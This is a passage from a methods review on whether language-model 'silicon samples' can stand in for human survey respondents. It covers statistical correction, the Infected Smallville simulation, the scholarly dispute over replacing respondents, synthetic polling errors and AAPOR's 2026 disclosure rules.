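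Adjusting the simulation to fit the participants causes a failure that is harder to notice. In the extreme case, each counterpart's prompt contains the participant's own answer to the item, and the model copies it. The counterparts then average 4.60, the same as the participants, and the two sets of answers have a correlation of 1. The best weight is close to 1, so the estimate becomes 4.60 − (4.60 − 6.00) = 6.00, which is the uncorrected simulated average with a very narrow interval around it. Trying a dozen prompts and keeping the one that best fits the participants is a milder form of the same mistake.

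The remedy is to adjust the model with one group of people and correct it with another. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between training a model and correcting it, the error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for the correction. The weight λ should likewise be estimated and applied on different people. Van Loon and Kanopka's software does this by cross-fitting: it splits the participants in half, estimates λ in each half and applies it to the other.

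### When nobody has answered the new question

Huang and colleagues use human answers to many similar questions to decide how many simulated answers to use for a new question that has no human answers. For each old question, they build an interval from the first k simulated answers and check whether it contains the human average. They then pick the largest k at which misses are still rare and use that many simulated answers for the new question. The intervals are deliberately wide, with twice the usual variance, and k ÷ 2 estimates how many real people's answers would be as informative as the model's.

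One study tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, each with at least 400 human answers, and on 412 mathematics questions that schoolchildren had answered online. The confidence intervals built from the simulated answers missed the true human value about as often as intended, or less often. On the opinion questions, GPT-4o's answers carried about as much information as answers from 58 people, the most of any model. On the mathematics questions, every model's answers were equivalent to those of about 20 people or fewer. The models are now old, but the difference shows that an estimate for one subject can't be used for another.

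This method widens the interval around the simulated average until it contains the human value as often as claimed, but it does not correct the average itself. That coverage holds only for new questions that resemble the old ones. For the FSMI, the large errors in opposite directions on two affiliation subscales would probably lead to a small k and an interval too wide to be useful.

### Correcting a treatment effect

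*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) extends the method to randomised experiments. The simplest version corrects the mean of each condition separately, then subtracts one corrected mean from the other. Each condition has its own λ because the model may predict one better than the other. In a more precise version, every simulated person answers under both conditions. This doubles the number of simulated answers, but a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings then largely cancels out.

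The software can plan a study from pilot data. Given $5,000 and the prices above, it recommended 970 people and 7,500 simulated respondents, spending 97 per cent of the money on people. This example used invented predictions that correlated with people's answers at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, far above any correlation found for actual language-model respondents.

The same invented data contain a mistake that makes the estimates too low. The true effect is 0.3, but the estimates that use both predictions are between 0.15 and 0.19, with narrower intervals than the human answers alone would give. The program generates both predictions from each person's actual answer, which the treatment has already raised in the treated group. The prediction of how a treated person would have answered without treatment is therefore too high. With a weight of 1, the formula gives an expected estimate of about 0.14,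 so the narrower interval surrounds the wrong value. In a real study, the prompts should contain only facts collected before random assignment.

To test the swine flu article, a team could recruit 200 people, give half of them the article and half a neutral one, and have all of them answer the six disease-avoidance items. It would also simulate how each participant, and a few thousand other adults, would answer after reading each article. The simulated people should not interact as the 25 Smallville agents do, because their answers would then not be independent. The Smallville agents also aren't copies of real people, so their answers can't be correlated with those of individual participants.

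With a human standard deviation of 1.4, the 200 people alone would measure the effect to within 0.39 points. Adding simulated answers with a correlation of 0.20 would narrow this to 0.38 points, and a correlation of 0.70 would narrow it to 0.28. Even without the simulated answers, the 200 people would be enough to tell whether people react by 2.7 points, as the agents did, or by about one point, the change in Americans' scores between the two survey waves.

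The simulation could be useful if the effect is small. With a standard deviation of about 1.1, the team would need about 1,860 people to measure the change in group affiliation to within a tenth of a point. If the correlation between simulated and human answers were 0.20, the team would need about 75 fewer people. If it were 0.70, they would need about 910 fewer.

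## Deciding which claims about people the results can carry

The number of human participants a team needs depends on what it wants to claim. Possible claims range from describing a model to predicting what one person thinks, with several in between, and a reader has to check each sentence of the conclusions against the evidence for the claim it makes.

### Eight claims, from weakest to strongest

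| Claim | Example | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| This model answers in this way | GPT-4.1-mini agents score about 6 after the article | Full prompts and settings, several runs, several wordings |
| A hypothesis is worth testing on people | Outbreak news may make people avoid strangers more than friends | The effect survives without hints and with another developer's model, and such simulations have a record of picking out real effects |
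| A questionnaire or procedure works as a pilot | The skip rules and scoring program handle every answer | Trial runs with extreme and invalid answers, then a few dozen people |
| An effect has this direction in people | Outbreak news raises disease avoidance | Correct signs in earlier human experiments on the subject, including small effects, absent effects and unpublished studies |
| An effect has this size in people | It raises disease avoidance by about one point | People's answers to the same items after the same article |
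| A population has this average | American adults average 4.6 | A recent random sample of that population, used to correct the simulation |
| Answers are spread in this way, or groups differ by this much | Women score half a point higher than men | The human spread, and enough people in each group to check the gap |
| One person thinks this | This customer avoids crowds | That person's own answers to new questions, and a comparison with a model that knows only basic demographic facts |

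Claims lower in the table generally require more features of the simulated answers to match human ones. The order is rough, since a simulation can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. In the 70 survey experiments that Hewitt and colleagues collected, GPT-4 ranked treatment effects well but exaggerated their size.

The table leaves out claims about why people behave as they do. *From Prompts to Constructs* ranks these above using a model as a tool, describing its behaviour and simulating people, and each level keeps the requirements of the levels below it. To simulate people, a model must match human data, and must still match it when the wording or task changes but the meaning doesn't. To explain human thought, researchers also need evidence that the model's internal processes are informative about human ones. A study can therefore correctly predict that people avoid strangers during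 an epidemic without supporting the theory that they do so because of an evolved behavioural immune system.

The claim that a simulated result makes a hypothesis worth testing implies that real effects show up in simulations more often than imaginary ones do. Readers tend to accept this claim readily, because a wrong guess wastes only one experiment. Hullman and colleagues cite a test on 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

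Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate hypotheses are true and that one model has both of those rates. About 16 true hypotheses and 66 false ones come out significant, so about 20 per cent of the significant hypotheses are true, the same share as among the original 100. This is a worst case, because the two rates may belong to different models and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect real effects. But the false positives have a general cause. A team can generate thousands of answers that hardly vary, which makes even a slight bias in the model statistically significant.

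Whether a simulated effect is statistically significant is therefore a poor filter. Its size relative to other simulated effects is a better one, although Hullman and colleagues warn that such rankings are coarser than they look. In a set of 12 simulated causal paths they describe, the model got the sign right for ten. The two it got wrong were among the smaller effects, and small effects are common in social science.

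Simulated answers are good at exposing mechanical faults in a pilot, such as a branch of the questionnaire that nobody can reach or a reversed item that the program scores the wrong way round. They are much less good at exposing the difficulties people have, such as fatigue. A pilot is partly meant to find out where people tire, and simulated respondents can't show this because they never tire, though some researchers count that as an advantage.

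### The Smallville conclusions, sentence by sentence

The following table grades the main statements that Choi and colleagues make in their discussion of Infected Smallville.

| Statement, in paraphrase | What it is about | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The swine flu threat notably reduced sociality among agents | This model | Supported, for the article and the prompt's hints together. Conversations and time in public places fell in all three runs |
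| Agents held shorter conversations | This model | Not established. The averages were 5.51 and 5.68 turns |
| News of the party spread more slowly | This model | Weak. Five minutes before the start, an average of 10.67 agents knew of it, against 12.67 without the article |
| Concern about infection directly motivated the changes | Why agents acted | Weak. The support is mostly the agents' own explanations |
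| The diabetes article confirmed that agents distinguish infectious from noninfectious threats | This model | Probably true, but one run cannot confirm it |
| The method allows realistic simulation of physical and social environments | Resemblance to people | Untested. The study has no human participants |
| The method allows preliminary tests of hypotheses that are hard to test otherwise | Whether a hypothesis is worth testing | Reasonable, if a test on people follows |

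The statement about motivation is a stronger claim than it looks. The agents' explanations draw on the same log as their scale answers, and Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which models' explanations left out parts of the input that had changed their answers. A better test would be to copy the town on the evening of 13 February, delete the agents' notes about infection from one copy, and see whether more agents in that copy went out the next day.

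The last statement also has a problem. Choi and colleagues have in mind hypotheses that are ethically or practically hard to test on people, but a simulation is least useful as a preliminary step when no human test can follow. Here, though, a human test is possible, because volunteers can read the newspaper article.

Choi and colleagues are more careful than many who run simulations. Their title limits the finding to "LLM agents", and they write that models draw chiefly on data from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. They also report that some agents in pilot testing tried to arrange meetings on Zoom, which did not exist in the town. The caution about training data is sound but doesn't go far enough, because it suggests that the results might at least hold for Americans. The agents' group-affiliation scores were 1.5 standard deviations above those of real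 Americans before any news arrived.

The evidence fully supports a less striking conclusion: "In three pairs of runs, GPT-4.1-mini agents whose planning prompt contained a swine flu article and related cues spent 83 fewer minutes in public places (95 per cent interval 11 to 154) than agents whose prompt lacked them. We have not tested whether people would do the same."

### The dispute over replacing respondents

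*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that five obstacles to simulating people are tractable: answers that are too uniform, systematic errors about particular groups, answers skewed toward pleasing the user, human-looking answers produced by processes unlike people's, and failure on unfamiliar material. The paper is optimistic because most studies have tried only a few of the available remedies. Researchers could, for example, put interviews into the prompt or ask the model to forecast people's answers as an expert instead of playing a respondent. For now, the paper recommends simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than a false alarm. Researchers might later use them for complete studies of policies that nobody could test on a whole society.

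Anthis and colleagues also point out a gap in the best evidence for their position. Hewitt and colleagues did not report how well GPT-4 predicted the effects that human forecasters found hard to predict, which are the ones scientists would most like to know in advance. Anthis and colleagues propose that teams publicly register simulated predictions alongside human experts' forecasts before collecting human data. This would take little effort and produce a track record free of memorised results.

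Hullman and colleagues accept exploratory use but hold that a simulation can replace people in a confirmatory study only under two conditions. The model must not have trained on the kind of scenario under study, and its errors must not distort the quantity that the study estimates. High average accuracy does not guarantee the second condition. Suppose Democrats and Republicans both give $20 to a charity, while the model predicts $22 for Democrats and $18 for Republicans (invented figures). The errors average zero, but the study reports a $4 gap between the parties that does not exist. In a regression with one explanatory variable Z, where ε is the model's error, the bias in the slope is

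bias = Cov(Z, ε) ÷ Var(Z)

With equal numbers in each party, this is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. The researcher can rule out such a bias only with human answers to the question being studied, so Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical correction.

Researchers can extend a simulation to scenarios that no person has seen by first defining a finite set of scenarios, such as 200 versions of an outbreak article that differ in severity, distance and source. People respond to a random 60 of them. The researchers use 30 to choose the best prompt and the other 30 to estimate the model's error. This estimate, with an ordinary confidence interval, applies to the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of the articles. It does not apply to an article outside the set, such as one on another subject.

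Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reject the use of models as participants altogether. They expect a model to respond similarly to texts with similar words, whatever the texts mean. To test this, they took 30 moral scenarios on which models and people had agreed closely, and changed a few words in each to change its meaning. For instance, they changed "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" to end in "to shave him". They had 374 Americans rate one version of the scenarios each, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The average rating for this item was −2.94 with the original wording and 0.48 with the new wording. GPT-4o mini's ratings were −3.90 and −3.82.

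Across the 30 scenarios, the average shift was 2.20 points for people, 0.42 for GPT-4o mini and 1.25 for Centaur, a model further trained on about ten million human answers from psychology experiments. The correlation between the models' and people's ratings fell from at least 0.97 on the original scenarios to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones.

The experiment is a good reason not to treat agreement on published materials as evidence about new ones, and it suggests that extra training on human answers didn't fix the problem. It is weaker evidence against all models, because the four models are old, the sample is 30 items, and some of the new versions are bizarre (in one, a man stops his wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens"). In Infected Smallville, a newer model did respond to meaning rather than wording, at least in the single diabetes run.

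Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof that no feasible procedure can learn, from observations alone, to respond as people do to every possible input. A particular study, however, needs a match only on its own question. Schröder and colleagues also repeat the objection that researchers who need human data to validate a simulation might as well use those data alone. Statistical correction only partly answers this objection while models predict individuals as poorly as Peng and colleagues found.

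The three camps agree more on everyday practice than their papers' titles suggest. Schröder and colleagues allow models for brainstorming, pilot testing and refining materials, much as Anthis and colleagues do. The camps disagree about whether success in past studies justifies trust in the next one. Anthis and colleagues think that a long enough record in one domain can justify it, at least for exploration. Schröder and colleagues think that it cannot, because a study worth running is by definition new. The evidence so far favours Hullman and colleagues' view that a record supports claims about scenarios from the same defined set, and that claims beyond that set need data from people. For claims about the direction of an effect, and those below it in the table of claims, this usually means a human sample.

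### Planning a study

Cummins (2026), in *Study planning is better served by Monte Carlo simulation than AI-generated participants*, objects to using language models' simulated answers even for choosing a sample size, a use that sceptics might otherwise accept. Monte Carlo simulation doesn't involve a language model. The researcher assumes an effect, a spread of answers and a sample size, has a computer generate perhaps 10,000 artificial data sets from them, and counts how often the planned analysis detects the effect. The researcher then repeats this for other plausible assumptions.

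For two groups of equal size, a formula gives nearly the same result. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of δ points at the usual 5 per cent level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ ÷ δ)²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. With σ = 1.4, the figure used earlier for disease avoidance, and a small correction for having to estimate σ, a test of the swine flu article would need these numbers:

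| Assumed effect | Where the assumption comes from | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2.74 points | The Smallville agents | 6 |
| 1.08 points | The change in Americans' scores between 2016–19 and 2020 | 28 |
| 0.5 points | A cautious guess | 124 |
| 0.3 points | A pessimistic guess | 343 |

A team that trusted the agents would recruit 12 people. If the real effect were 1.08 points, its study would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

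Cummins's main argument is that every line of a Monte Carlo plan is an assumption that others can inspect and dispute, whereas a silicon sample's assumptions are hidden in the model. Two researchers with equally sensible prompts can get very different estimates, as Cummins did across 252 configurations, and have no way to find out why. Changing the temperature does not help them explore how much people might disagree. A Monte Carlo plan can also include earlier findings as explicit numbers, while nobody can tell how much weight a model gives to findings in its prompt.

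The best reply is that researchers have to get the assumed effect from somewhere, and for a new question that may be a hunch or published studies that exaggerate effects themselves. A model that has ranked real effects as well as GPT-4 did is a better source than many hunches, especially for choosing which of five interventions to test. Cummins anticipates part of this reply and answers that a configuration that works for one quantity or subject can fail for another. That is a persuasive argument against using a simulated effect as the only input, but a weaker one against including it as one row in a table like the one above. A team that included it would still have to choose a sample size large enough to detect the smaller effects it considers plausible.

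Both sides think language models can help write the planning program. Hullman and colleagues also suggest asking a model for artificial data that violate the researcher's expectations, to test whether the planned analysis still works. Cummins adds that the researcher must check the code and choose the assumed values.

### Polls, campaigns and professional rules

The difference between simulated and human answers matters most when results are reported outside the research literature. The Straits Times' *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (2026) describes a story on maternal health policy by the US news site Axios, which cited findings that most people trusted their doctors and nurses. The findings came from a computer simulation by the start-up Aaru, with no human respondents. Axios later added an editor's note and a clarification. The claim was about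 a population's average, which requires a sample of that population. Simulated answers about trust are also risky to rely on, since the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested said more often than their human counterparts that people can be trusted.

Political campaigns are another market. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviews Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team studied when parties can use simulated focus groups. A campaign usually wants to know how particular groups of voters differ, and claims about such differences are among the most demanding in the table. In the Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public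 opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. A campaign that relied on them could overlook voters who disagree with most of their group.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) rewrote its rules in 2026 to address AI-generated answers. AAPOR's *Code of Ethics* (2026) defines participants and respondents as human beings and distinguishes them from AI-generated answers, including those from digital twins. According to AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026), researchers must identify AI-generated responses, explain how they created artificial samples, give the number of human responses behind each estimate and acknowledge the limitations that AI tools introduce. The March draft, AAPOR's *Proposed Code for member review* (2026), also reserved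 "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people.

The rule on human responses would have prevented the Axios error, because the number of human responses to report was zero. Rules on precision also stop researchers from reporting the tiny margin of error that thousands of simulated answers seem to justify. AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), a list for its Transparency Initiative, reserves the usual margin of error for samples drawn with known probabilities. Researchers with other human samples may give a measure of precision only if they define it and describe the model and assumptions behind it.

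50+1, a site that averages polls, excludes synthetic polls because extra simulated respondents add no new information about the public. Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president for methods, says in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) that Pew does not simulate public opinion with AI. The research firm Verian accepts statisticians using AI to extend existing data, but objects to purely synthetic samples, partly because firms rarely document how much their prompts and settings change the results.

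The organisations that take these positions make their living from human respondents or from polls of them, so they have an interest in the answer, but their factual claims agree with the academic evidence on averages, spread and subgroups. *From Prompts to Constructs* recommends that journal reviewers and editors ask for more evidence of reliability and validity for stronger claims.

### A reporting checklist

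A report on simulated questionnaire answers should give:

- the main claim in one sentence, naming either the model or the human population it describes;
- the number of human respondents (zero if there were none), with the date and method of recruitment, separately from the number of agents and of independent runs;
- the dated model version, the settings, the full prompts and the source of the personas;
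- every prompt and configuration the team tried, and which one it chose before seeing results;
- scores for each run, in points on the scale, with an interval calculated across runs;
- the result with another model, with other wordings, and without any cue that suggests the expected answer;
- a human comparison that fits the claim (a treatment effect for a claim about an effect, a spread for a claim about disagreement), from data that played no part in choosing the prompt;
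- the word "simulated" in the title, the table headings and any press release.
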